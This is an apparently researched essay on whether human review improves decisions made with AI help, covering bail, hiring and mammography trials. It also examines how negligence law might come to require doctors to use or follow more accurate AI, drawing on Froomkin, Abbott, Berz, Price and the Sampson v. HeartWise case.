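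Judges also respond to the prospect of blame. Albright, an economist, compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithmic recommendation. In borderline cases, recommendations of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent, which fits the idea that judges are blamed less for a mistake if the algorithm made it too. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, yet misconduct rates hardly changed. A change in the number of overrides is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone is predicting.

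### Managers who hire against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 firms hiring for routine service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whom they liked. The firms cared a great deal about how long workers stayed, because every new worker needed paid training and half left within about 99 days.

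Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25 per cent longer, but some of that gain was lost where managers often ignored the ratings. Managers made an exception when they hired a yellow applicant while passing over a green one, or a red applicant while passing over either. Among 445 managers, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time.

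Outcomes are missing here for the applicants whom nobody hired. Hoffman and colleagues partly filled this gap by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. Compared with the red applicants chosen ahead of them, greens stayed roughly 14 per cent longer and yellows 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over in favour of yellows stayed 4 per cent longer, but that estimate was too noisy to rely on. Managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity, since in the firms that recorded output, workers at sites with more exceptions produced no more per hour.

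This evidence is weaker than the bail study's. Nobody assigned managers to applicants at random, and the data do not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as if she had ignored the test. The statistical controls reduce that problem but do not remove it. Hoffman and colleagues also think that a manager's judgement may be more valuable in skilled jobs, or where she will work with the person she hires.

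### Breast screening

The evidence closest to the radiologist's lung scan comes from breast screening, where two people usually read each mammogram. The largest randomised trial is MASAI, in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results, covering 105,934 women, in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Half the women had the usual two readers. For the other half, an AI decided whether each scan needed one reader or two and marked suspicious areas for the readers.

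Readers with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for the usual pairs of readers, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women, the same as without AI. Interval cancers, which screening misses and which come to light before the next appointment or within two years of the last one, fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women. That fall could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI support was not appreciably worse. Sánchez adds that AI support cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. But MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists made the AI's decisions better or worse.

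A Spanish trial went further and let the AI clear scans it rated low-risk without a radiologist reading them. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared this method with having two radiologists read every scan, using both on the same scans from 31,301 women. With the AI method, the radiologists read only the scans it had not cleared, with its help. This cut their workload by 63.6 per cent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also led to 14.8 per cent more women being recalled for further tests, a larger rise than the trial's limit allowed. Clearing a scan cannot detect a cancer, so the additional cancers must have come from the scans that radiologists still read. The automatic clearing showed that radiologists could leave most scans to the AI without a fall in overall detection.

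A British study shows most directly what happens when people overrule the machine. In NHS screening, if two readers disagree about a mammogram, others arbitrate. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with a Google AI on old scans from two London centres, covering 45,602 women after exclusions. The researchers knew which of the women had developed cancer over roughly the next three years. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that needed it under the new arrangement.

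| | Before arbitration | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| All cancers caught | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The "before" column counts a woman as recalled if either the AI or the first human reader wanted to recall her. The detection rates look low because the cancers counted include some that nobody found at the original screening. After arbitration, most of the AI's chance to find cancers years earlier was gone, and the AI arrangement did about as well as two human readers, who caught 48.0 per cent of cancers and cleared 96.5 per cent of healthy women.

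But the arbitrators also prevented needless recalls. There were 723 women with cancer and 44,879 without, so the percentages mean that arbitration stopped the recall of about 117 women with cancer and about 3,860 without. That is 33 needless recalls avoided for each cancer missed. The arbitrators made the decisions worse if a delayed diagnosis does more than 33 times as much harm as a needless recall, and better if it does less.

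Some of the cancers the arbitrators missed were also ones the AI had found by luck. The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of these cases, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place. A reader who saw healthy tissue at the marked spot and decided against a recall had reasoned sensibly from the evidence. In another 24 cases, however, the AI had marked only the cancer.

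*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* isolates the AI's own decisions, which the results above do not. It tested the same version of the program alone on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS services. The AI caught 54.1 per cent of cancers and cleared 94.3 per cent of healthy women, while the first human reader caught 43.7 per cent and cleared 95.2 per cent. Compared with the results after arbitration, the AI alone would catch about five more of every 100 cancers and recall about 25 more of every 1,000 healthy women. This comparison is rough because the two studies covered different sets of scans, but it suggests that the human check reduced unnecessary recalls and increased missed cancers. Whether that made the decisions better or worse depends on how much weight each kind of mistake is given.

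### Why people accept wrong answers and reject right ones

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, is the best-known explanation for poor teamwork between people and AI. Sánchez cites experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave them a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Even doctors trained in AI were misled by its errors. Most of these studies were small or artificial, and Sánchez treats them as warnings rather than measurements of how often automation bias occurs on a ward.

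Automation bias cannot explain why a person working with a machine does worse than the machine alone, though, because a radiologist who accepts every answer is as accurate as the program. The pair does worse only if the person rejects correct answers. The hotel-review experiment and the bail study therefore both suggest that people trusted their own judgement too much, at least in the cases where they chose to disagree with the machine. The same person can make both mistakes, accepting some of the program's wrong answers and doubting some of its right ones.

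The NHS arbitrators plainly distrusted the AI. They were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87 per cent of the 93 cases where they wrongly overruled it, compared with 48 per cent of all the AI cases they arbitrated. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms on file, compared with half of the women in the AI cases overall. Comparing a scan with an older one probably helps a reader on average, but a spot that seems unchanged after three years also gives her a reason to dismiss a correct warning, much as the weaker judges found reasons in a defendant's address.

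People could avoid both errors if they knew when the machine was likely to fail. Developers have tried to tell them by showing how confident the AI is or explaining its answer, but on average neither made a significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Information about the patient may matter more. Angelova and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also received this information.

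Loss of skill could make this problem worse over time. During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that in a trial with 685 patients, AI that highlighted possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. But in another study, the share that doctors found when working without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after their clinics began using such AI routinely.

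That study only compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that keeps a doctor in charge to catch the machine's errors is also weakening her ability to catch them. Nearly everyone in today's experiments learned the job without AI, so the results may overstate how many errors the next generation will catch.

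### When a human check helps

People improve decisions most when they are better at the task than the AI, or when they have relevant information that it lacks and they can tell how much that information matters. The best bail judges met the second condition. Most of their colleagues had the same reports but made decisions worse, so having extra information is not enough. People who are less accurate than the AI can also help, provided they make different mistakes from it and a rule fixed in advance sets how much their answers count.

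Human review tends to do harm when the AI is clearly better, both are working from the same facts, and the reviewer can override the AI whenever she feels sure. If she accepts every AI answer, her review does nothing for accuracy, but the hospital still pays for her time. To tell which is happening, a hospital needs to know what she thought before she saw the AI's answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), which derives formal conditions for a person and an AI together to outperform either alone, draws on seven clinical studies that recorded this. Doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision, so the researchers could see every change of mind and whether it was for the better.

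The evidence is far from ordinary practice, and some of those studies used a simulated AI. The cases in Zöller and colleagues' data came from an editorial board that may have preferred instructive ones, leaving out both the very common and the very rare. Zöller and colleagues describe their gains as probably an upper bound on what clinics could expect. Arbitrators who know they are reading old scans may also be bolder or more careless than they would be with a woman waiting for the result.

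The machine's lead can also shrink outside the test. Researchers often measure a program by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* puts the average AUC for AI reading mammograms alone at about 0.89, but in a new screening programme it could be expected to fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. When the Google system ran live at 12 NHS sites, without affecting anyone's care, the scans differed so much from the earlier ones that its threshold for recalling patients had to be reset.

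Outside researchers tested a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after hospitals had already started using it, and found an AUC of only 0.63. A doctor who often overrode a model that weak might well have been right to. But according to Sánchez, routine use had not revealed the problem. A doctor can notice that a warning makes no sense for a particular patient, but detecting a general decline in accuracy requires counting results across many patients.

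## When does a more accurate machine become the standard a professional must meet?

Suppose a hospital finds that its program alone reads lung scans more accurately than its radiologists do, even when they have the program's help. Under negligence law, the standard of care can rise as better methods arrive, but lawyers disagree about whether greater accuracy is enough to raise it. If it is, a radiologist who leaves the program off and misses a tumour has fallen below the standard, and one who misses a tumour after seeing the program's warning and disagreeing with it may have too.

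### From a better machine to a duty to use it

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) makes the fullest argument that the law will require the use of a better machine. To count as better, a machine must miss less disease without raising more false alarms, or raise fewer false alarms without missing more disease, and the difference must be statistically significant. The AI that read NHS mammograms on its own would narrowly fail this test, because it caught about ten more of every 100 cancers than the first human reader but wrongly flagged slightly more healthy women. Froomkin and colleagues think a court might still call such a program superior, though their argument does not depend on that.

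American law has become less willing to let doctors set their own standard. Doctors used to have two defences that tug owners lacked. They could point to the custom of their profession, and under the "locality rule" courts compared them only with doctors in similar places, so a village surgeon did not have to keep up with a city hospital. Both defences have weakened. By 2009 almost half the states judged doctors by what a reasonable doctor would do instead of what most doctors did. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law judges often follow, approved its first restatement of malpractice law. It also moves away from strict reliance on custom, according to Medical Economics (2025).

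New devices have become part of the standard of care before. In 1910 a court in Washington State heard that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care", and declined to treat the lack of an X-ray as decisive. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a claim. Automated defibrillators became the standard of care for emergency crews in 1988, when a working group of the American Heart Association endorsed them, about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use.

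In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held that it was negligent not to test a patient under 40 for glaucoma, even though eye specialists did not routinely test patients that young. The court reasoned that the test was cheap and the disease damages sight. No other court followed the decision directly, so it is weak support for a general duty to adopt whatever works.

Electronic fetal monitoring, which tracks a baby's heartbeat during labour, shows the risk of setting a standard of care too soon. Early studies suggested that it would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those hopes, but by then monitoring was the standard of care, and patients kept winning malpractice cases over it. A court that made an AI program compulsory based on early trials could repeat the mistake.

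Froomkin and colleagues expect AI to spread faster than most medical devices, because a hospital can send images to a program running elsewhere without buying a new scanner or retraining its surgeons. In Hand's terms, the burden of the precaution is small unless the maker charges an extortionate price. Berz doubts that the burden is so small, and notes that NHS guidance lists 29 compliance steps for adopting an AI tool, 20 of them legally necessary. But a hospital takes most of those steps only once and can spread the cost over thousands of scans.

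If the argument holds, a doctor or hospital that doesn't use a proven program, and has no good excuse, runs a substantial risk of liability. Relying on the program becomes the safe course, and a doctor who overrides it takes "a terrible malpractice risk" because the program's record is better than hers.

### How the duty could push doctors out

At first, a doctor and a program together might do better than either alone, and ordinary negligence law would then require both. That requirement would last only until the program alone did as well as the pair. The pooled experiments suggest that this has already happened in some tasks, since people using an AI that was better than they were usually did worse than the AI alone.

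The hospital would then be paying for a program and for a radiologist who adds nothing measurable to it. Froomkin and colleagues expect insurers and managers to try to save money by giving each remaining radiologist more scans to check. As her workload grows, she checks each scan less carefully, but her liability stays the same. She becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Eventually the radiologists rebel, or their insurance premiums cancel out the savings, or the program becomes so reliable that the hospital stops using human readers.

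The prediction that radiology would disappear as a specialty has less evidence behind it than any other step in the argument. A survey at 17 Canadian medical schools did find that fear of AI had discouraged many students from choosing radiology. But in 2017–18, applications for American training posts in diagnostic radiology made up a larger share of the total than in any year since 2010. The breast-screening trials published in 2026 also still relied on radiologists to read the scans most likely to show cancer.

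If radiologists disappeared, future programs could be harder to train, because most medical AI learns from images that experts have labelled. When a hospital buys a scanner that takes sharper pictures, a radiologist adapts to them, but the program may need a large new set of labelled images. An old program can sometimes supply these labels, but only if the same patients are scanned on both the old and new machines. With CT scans, this exposes many people to an extra dose of radiation.

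The problem gets worse if AI also chooses the treatment. Suppose a program always recommends a drug for a certain cancer. Doctors then collect no new evidence on whether radiotherapy would have worked better, and the program is later trained on the results of its own decisions. Froomkin and colleagues argue that nobody could be confident the program was still improving, though they do not claim that its accuracy must fall. They add that an error might go unnoticed for years because missed tumours can take that long to appear.

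Hospitals can get some labels without asking a radiologist. They can follow screened patients to see who develops cancer, then use those outcomes to train the next version of the AI. Froomkin and colleagues accept that this is possible but consider it slow and laborious. They also discuss taxing medical AI to pay for a small corps of expert radiologists to audit the programs and label new images. They find the idea attractive but think it would be hard to decide how large the corps should be and to recruit good people. The proposal suits the problem they describe rather well, because expertise can be preserved without having a radiologist read every scan.

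### Requiring a doctor anyway

They would prefer to change the standard of care. Legislators or judges would define it as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor, so a hospital that let the program decide alone would be in breach even if the program was just as accurate without the doctor's review.

They first considered two milder changes. One would bar patients from suing a doctor for not using AI, which would remove a good reason to adopt tools that help patients. The other would make a doctor liable for overriding the AI only if she was grossly negligent, but would leave her liable for failing to override it when she should have. They worry that this would encourage too many overrides. Under their own rule, a patient could not win simply by showing that the doctor had rejected the AI's answer, but the doctor would still have to show on ordinary evidence that her decision was appropriate.

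Froomkin and colleagues know that their rule departs from the result negligence law would otherwise reach. If a doctor and a program together are demonstrably better than the program alone, negligence law will already require the doctor. Their rule therefore makes a difference only once she no longer improves the results, when an ordinary court would let the hospital do without her. They concede that the rule will be expensive, that some patients may be unable to afford care as a result, and that others will have worse outcomes than they would without it. They admit that the rule seems slightly Luddite, but call it the "least-worst" solution.

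Overriding the program can help future patients but harm current ones. When the radiologist with 1,000 scans overrides it 60 times and is right in 25, she produces 25 examples that could help improve a future program. The other 35 overrides provide no useful examples, and each leaves a patient with a worse decision. As the program improves, it makes fewer errors for her to find, so more patients receive a wrong answer for each useful example.

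The rule also depends on the word "meaningful", which Froomkin and colleagues admit is vague and would leave judges to define case by case. If judges accept a ten-second glance, the law will require hospitals to employ experts who take the blame for the machine's errors without having time to catch them. If judges insist on a full independent reading, hospitals will keep their experts but save nothing on salaries.

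### The reasonable computer

In *The Reasonable Computer*, law professor Abbott (2018) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same prospect. He argues that once computers are safer than people at a task and practical to use, courts should judge people by what a computer would have done.

Abbott starts from the old and harsh rule that people can be liable for failing to meet a standard of care beyond their abilities. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English court refused to lower the standard for a man of below-average intelligence. In *Roberts v Ring* (1919), an American court held a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing liable for running over a boy, because a reasonable driver could have stopped. The rationale is that a victim's injuries are no less severe when the defendant was doing his best. Abbott argues that the same reasoning will apply to everyone when computers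 outperform all people.

His main example is a driver travelling at 40 miles an hour when a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead. If a self-driving version of the same car would have stopped in about 100 feet, a driver who hits the child would be liable, even if no reasonable human driver could have stopped in time. The claimant would first have to prove that a computer could perform the task and that it was practical for the defendant to use one. The ordinary standard would still apply if no such computer existed, if the defendant could not get one, if it cost too much, or if there was some overriding reason not to automate, such as a regulation requiring a human operator.

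Abbott values the freedom to drive and would not forbid it, but he would make human drivers pay for accidents that a computer would have avoided. He describes this as essentially strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, and expects insurance premiums to persuade most people to stop driving themselves.

His proposal covers any task that a computer can take over, including medical diagnosis. Applied to the radiologist's 1,000 scans, it would make her answer for every harmful error that the machine would have avoided:

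| How the decision is made | Errors she signs | Errors the machine would have avoided |
|---|---|---|
| She works without the machine | 300 | 240 |
| She accepts every answer | 100 | 0 |
| 60 overrides, 25 right | 110 | 35 |
| 60 overrides, 35 right | 90 | 25 |

A radiologist who insists on working alone would face up to 240 successful claims. One who accepts every answer from the computer would face none, even though she signs 100 errors, because the computer would have made the same errors. The last row is more troubling because this radiologist's patients do better than they would with the machine alone, yet she could have to pay for 25 mistakes and would get no credit for the 35 patients she rescued. Abbott designed the rule to reduce accidents, but it would encourage her to stop overriding the machine, which would leave her patients worse off. He accepts that the safest arrangement may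 combine people and computers, but a court deciding one patient's case has no obvious way to reward a good record with the others.

Abbott has a good reason for looking at the individual case. He compares his test with a less radical one, which asks whether a reasonable person would have used the computer. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times safer than a human driver in general but half as safe on ice. A careful driver skids on black ice and hurts someone. Under the less radical test, she might be liable simply for driving, because self-driving cars are safer in general. Under Abbott's test, she would probably escape liability, because the computer would probably have crashed too. Similarly, a program that reads children's scans badly would not set the standard for a radiologist reading a child's scan.

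Abbott's exception for regulations could also protect radiologists. If legislators adopted the rule that Froomkin and colleagues propose, a human would have to review every scan, and that requirement would be an overriding reason not to automate. Abbott (2020) again argued in *Reasonable Robots* that accident law should encourage automation.

### Why a better average may not create a duty

Berz, writing about English law, denies that a program's better record can create a duty by itself. The record is an average, so a program that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor being sued. To prove negligence, she argues, the patient would have to show that the program's advantage was decisive for this doctor and this patient, which will rarely be possible.

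This asks too much of the patient in one respect. The standard of care is objective, as Berz herself explains, so a radiologist cannot use her own lack of skill as a defense. It is not obvious why the patient should have to prove how skilled the radiologist is. The objection mainly helps a radiologist whose own record is better than the program's, and she could submit that record as evidence.

The point about the individual patient is stronger, but it needs qualifying. Berz compares AI statistics with those in *XYZ Ltd v Schering Health Care Ltd* (2002), a case about contraceptive pills and cardiovascular injury. The court had to consider whether a raised risk across a population could show what had caused a particular person's injury. With a missed tumour, there is usually less to infer, because later scans or surgery show that it was there, and an expert may be able to run the program on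 the old scan. The population figures are relevant instead to whether going without the program was reasonable at the time, given its record.

Berz also objects that nobody can weigh the costs and risks of an opaque system. Hand's formula requires an estimate of the probability of harm. She argues that doctors cannot estimate that probability for the patient in front of them if they cannot see a program's data, design or thresholds, and that "the law cannot mandate what cannot be meaningfully evaluated". She cites research in which AI models of a kind widely used in hospitals failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

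But researchers can measure how often a program is wrong without seeing inside it, much as a trial can show that a drug works without explaining how. Berz replies that a doctor who prescribes an approved drug knows it has met clear standards of safety and effectiveness, and that approval of an AI system does not yet give that assurance. This is a good argument against relying on a poorly tested program, but it is much weaker when the program has been through a large trial, at least for patients like those who took part.

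She also warns that a good average can hide poor results for some groups. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients have a rare condition that seldom appeared in the program's training data. The program is right for 54 of them and for 846 of the other 900, so its total is still 900 correct answers. The radiologist is right for 70 per cent of each group. If the radiologist always follows the program, 216 more patients in the larger group get the right answer, but 16 fewer in the smaller group do.

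Berz objects that this sacrifices the few for the many. A court could instead limit the duty to the 900 patients whom the program helps. Froomkin and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers could warn doctors about types of case in which humans are still better. But a court cannot know whom the duty would harm until somebody tests the program on enough patients from the smaller groups and publishes the results. Berz adds that a doctor who knows a program does worse for people like her patient may have to tell the patient, since a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant.

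### Using a tool and following its answer

Because accuracy is not enough for her, Berz makes the duty depend on what institutions have done to make the tool safe to rely on. She sets four main conditions:

- A regulator has approved the program for this use. In Britain that means a UKCA or CE mark, which mainly covers safety and technical compliance.
- A body such as NICE or one of the royal colleges, which represent the medical specialties, has endorsed it. NICE examines whether a tool works in practice and is worth its cost.
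- Doctors can find out before they use the program what it is for, what data it learned from and where it performs badly.
- Doctors can interpret each output in clinical terms. The program might highlight the part of a scan that most influenced its answer, for example, or indicate that the patient is unlike those in its training data.

The first three conditions create a duty to use the tool, so a radiologist who does not use it must explain why. Berz would excuse this if the tool was unavailable, the patient fell outside the group it was designed for, or the patient refused. Unease about AI or an anecdote about an error would not be enough.

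The duty to follow the program's answer also requires that the output be interpretable and that the tool suit the patient. Even when these conditions are met, Berz would let the radiologist depart from the recommendation if she takes it seriously and has a clinical reason. If she opens the program, reads its warning, compares the scan with an older one and decides that the spot is a scar, she has met her duty to use the program. Whether she has breached her duty to follow it depends on how good her reason was.

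The rival accounts distinguish less sharply between a duty to consult the machine and a duty to follow it. Froomkin and colleagues assume a machine so much better than doctors that a duty to consult it soon becomes pressure to follow it. Abbott asks only whether the computer would have avoided the harm, so under his test it doesn't matter whether the radiologist ignored the program or studied its answer carefully.

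Endorsement has some advantages over leaving the decision to individual doctors or judges. NICE can examine trials that a busy radiologist has no time to read, and English courts already give its guidance weight. Berz cites NICE's 2024 guidance on AI software for stroke as an example of such endorsement. The defibrillator became compulsory in much the same way.

But an endorsement can go out of date, as the Google mammography system's recall threshold did. A court should therefore ask whether the hospital was using the endorsed version, and whether anyone had checked it since the endorsement. Berz accepts that professional custom can take the place of formal guidance once competent doctors generally rely on a program for a certain task, and that the Bolam and Bolitho tests then apply as usual.

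### An unopened tool and an unexplained warning

Suppose NICE has endorsed a program for reading lung scans, and a hospital has installed it and trained its staff to use it. One radiologist never opens the program. She reads a scan as clear and misses a tumour that the program would have flagged.

She would probably lose on any of these accounts. Froomkin and colleagues would fault her for not using a proven tool, and Abbott for missing a tumour that the computer would have caught. Berz would presume her negligent unless she had a good explanation. Current English law supports the same result, because an unexplained departure from NICE guidance is already evidence of a breach.

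It may be harder to prove what the program would have found, especially if the hospital has kept no copy of the version it had then. Berz thinks courts could hold such gaps against the party that should have kept the evidence. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), the court judged an employee's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to take the noise measurements that the law required. She writes that, by the same logic, a party that uses a black box "may not be permitted to hide inside it". Courts are likely to draw this inference only where someone had a duty to keep the missing records, so it would help a patient more against a hospital that deleted its logs than against one that had no reason to keep them.

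In a variation on this case, the radiologist uses a program that is right nine times in ten but outputs only "recall" or "clear". It returns "recall". She sees nothing wrong, so she signs the scan off, and the patient turns out to have a tumour.

Abbott would hold her liable. Froomkin and colleagues think existing law is moving toward the same result, though under their own rule she could defend her decision on the evidence. Berz would find no duty to follow the program, writing that "a recommendation that cannot be interrogated cannot readily ground a duty of compliance".

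A well-known example supports her. Researchers built a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the others at home. According to Froomkin and colleagues, the network was generally more accurate than models built from known medical rules, but it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did survive more often, because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. A doctor who followed the network would have sent them home, but one who could see that asthma had lowered the risk score would have known something was wrong.

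Explanations do not always help. They made no significant difference on average in the pooled experiments, and the NHS arbitrators rejected some correct recalls even when the AI had marked only the cancer. Froomkin and colleagues point out that humans easily explain their own decisions too, but that nobody should assume those explanations are accurate.

In practice the radiologist can also investigate the warning rather than obey or ignore it. Berz says that when the stakes are high and a program gives no reason for its answer, a doctor who relies on it may first have to investigate further. The same should apply to a doctor who rejects it. A second look is a small burden compared with the harm it can prevent, so a court could find this radiologist negligent for signing off the scan without looking again or asking a colleague. It would not have to decide that she had to follow a warning the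 program could not explain. If she looked again, asked a colleague and still saw nothing, she would have a good defence under ordinary negligence law, but none under Abbott's rule.

### What courts and professional bodies had decided by late 2026

No court appears to have found a professional negligent merely for not using an AI system, and no leading professional body or guideline appears to have declared non-use negligent. Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations, and thinks most fields of medicine are far from treating reliance on AI as ordinary practice. In June, Physicians Practice (2026) wrote that courts, regulators and lawyers were only starting to deal with whether it is negligent not to use a widely available tool that could have prevented a missed diagnosis.

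Many people expect AI to become part of the standard of care. The radiologist Nina Kottler predicts in Diagnostic Imaging's *What About Medicolegal Issues When AI Becomes the Standard of Care?* (2026) that this will eventually happen. The economist Anton Korinek also sees medicine moving in that direction, but says in Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* that the profession is "not quite there yet" and must first reach a consensus that using AI is best practice. The article also includes advice that doctors who do not use AI should tell their patients so and get their consent to go without its benefits.

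In England, the clearest warning concerns lawyers, who "could be negligent" for failing to use AI, according to the heading of Legal Futures' report on the taskforce's non-binding July statement. The heading does not specify which tools or tasks this would apply to.

The American Medical Association, the main American doctors' organisation, has concentrated on the liability of doctors who do use AI. It published a brief that divides responsibility for clinical AI among doctors, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Later in November it called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the doctor used it as intended. It also wants hospitals, insurers and technology companies to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular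 product (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). Such laws would reduce the legal risk of using AI, making it harder for a doctor to cite fear of liability as a reason for not using it.

Doctors may also feel pressure to follow AI before any court orders them to. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that researchers have found that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

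## Who is blamed when a person follows the machine, and when a person overrides it?

In principle, a doctor faces little risk under American malpractice law if she overrides an AI system to treat a patient as other doctors would. But potential jurors seem less forgiving. In experiments using hypothetical malpractice cases, people judged doctors more harshly for rejecting a correct answer from the AI than for accepting a wrong one.

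### Why accepted practice is the safe choice

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses an AI tool to help choose the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The tool may recommend the usual dose or an unusual one. Its advice may be right or wrong for this patient, and the doctor may follow it or give the other dose. That makes eight possible outcomes under current law:

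| The AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual dose, and right** | Good outcome, no liability | Injury, liability |
| **Usual dose, but wrong** | Injury, no liability | Good outcome, no liability |
| **Unusual dose, and right** | Good outcome, no liability | Injury, no liability |
| **Unusual dose, but wrong** | Injury, liability | Good outcome, no liability |

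The doctor is liable in only two of the eight cases, where she gives the unusual dose and it harms the patient. It makes no difference whether the AI recommended that dose. If she gives the usual dose, she is not liable, even when the AI correctly advised against it.

This is because American courts mostly set the standard of care for doctors by asking what other specialists would have done. A cautious doctor therefore uses the AI to check decisions she would have made anyway. Price and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, call this the "safest" use of medical AI in terms of liability. They see it as a problem because an AI can improve on accepted practice only when doctors act on advice that departs from it.

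Two of the outcomes would change if following the AI became accepted practice. A doctor who gave the unusual dose on the AI's mistaken advice would have a defence, and a doctor who rejected the AI's correct advice to give that dose could be liable. Price and colleagues, quoted by HealthExec, predict that relying on AI to depart from standard care "will likely be a defense to liability well before" doctors become liable for rejecting its advice. Many American states protect a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession, much as *Bolam* does in England. Once a respectable minority follows the AI, this rule protects them. It also protects doctors who keep to the old practice, but that protection ends when hardly any respectable doctors still defend the practice or when something like Berz's conditions for a duty to follow the AI is met.

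The table suits treatment better than diagnosis, because a drug has a usual dose but there is no usual answer to whether a particular scan shows a tumour. Accepted practice requires the radiologist to read the scan carefully, and careful reading might lead to either answer. If she dismisses the AI's flag and is wrong, she can't defend herself by saying most radiologists call most scans clear. She has to persuade the court that she read this one properly, and the patient's lawyer will use the flag as evidence that she didn't.

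### A normal report and a death

The Alabama Supreme Court considered a doctor's reliance on software in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* in May 2023. Josh Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of a congenital heart defect, wanted to know whether he had inherited it. In August 2015 he went to Isaac Health, a local clinic owned by two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor.

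The clinic ran a heart-screening programme under licence from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

The report listed Josh's heart ultrasound as normal. That test measured only the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and Saylor later testified that nobody had interpreted the film itself before Josh died. Saylor had read the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and thought it was normal. One of the family's experts agreed that it could be read as normal. Their other expert, a cardiologist, said its quality was so poor that he would have asked for a new one.

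Four weeks after the tests, a nurse practitioner went through the report with Josh. His mother testified that he asked whether he was healthy and could go on and live his life, and that the nurse said yes. Josh collapsed and died 17 days later. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued. The trial judge ruled for all the defendants without a trial, and she appealed.

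| Claim | Result of the appeal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Failed | Several, set out below |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Could continue | There was evidence that Josh had relied on the company's website |
| Negligence by the doctors and clinic | Could continue | They had never asked the judge to dismiss it |
| Fraud by the clinic | Failed | There was no evidence that its sign and brochures had changed what Josh did |

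The negligence claim against HeartWise failed on these grounds:

- Under the licence, HeartWise had to enter the measurements correctly and supply accurate screening criteria. Interpreting tests, making diagnoses and referring patients to specialists were the doctors' responsibilities, and those were what Alicia Sampson complained about.
- She had no evidence that HeartWise had entered the data wrongly or used inaccurate criteria. Her cardiologist said that the programme was meant for people in their fifties, and he blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through it.
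- She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but her complaint had not said so and neither expert had testified to it.
- The errors she alleged were errors in medical care. A special Alabama statute governs claims of that kind, and she had conceded that it did not apply to HeartWise.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes the result to the licence, which left final medical decisions to the clinic. The licence mattered because it showed who was responsible for what. But the court did not hold that a developer can avoid all liability with such a clause. A patient who claimed from the start that the software was badly designed, and had an expert to support her, might have had more success.

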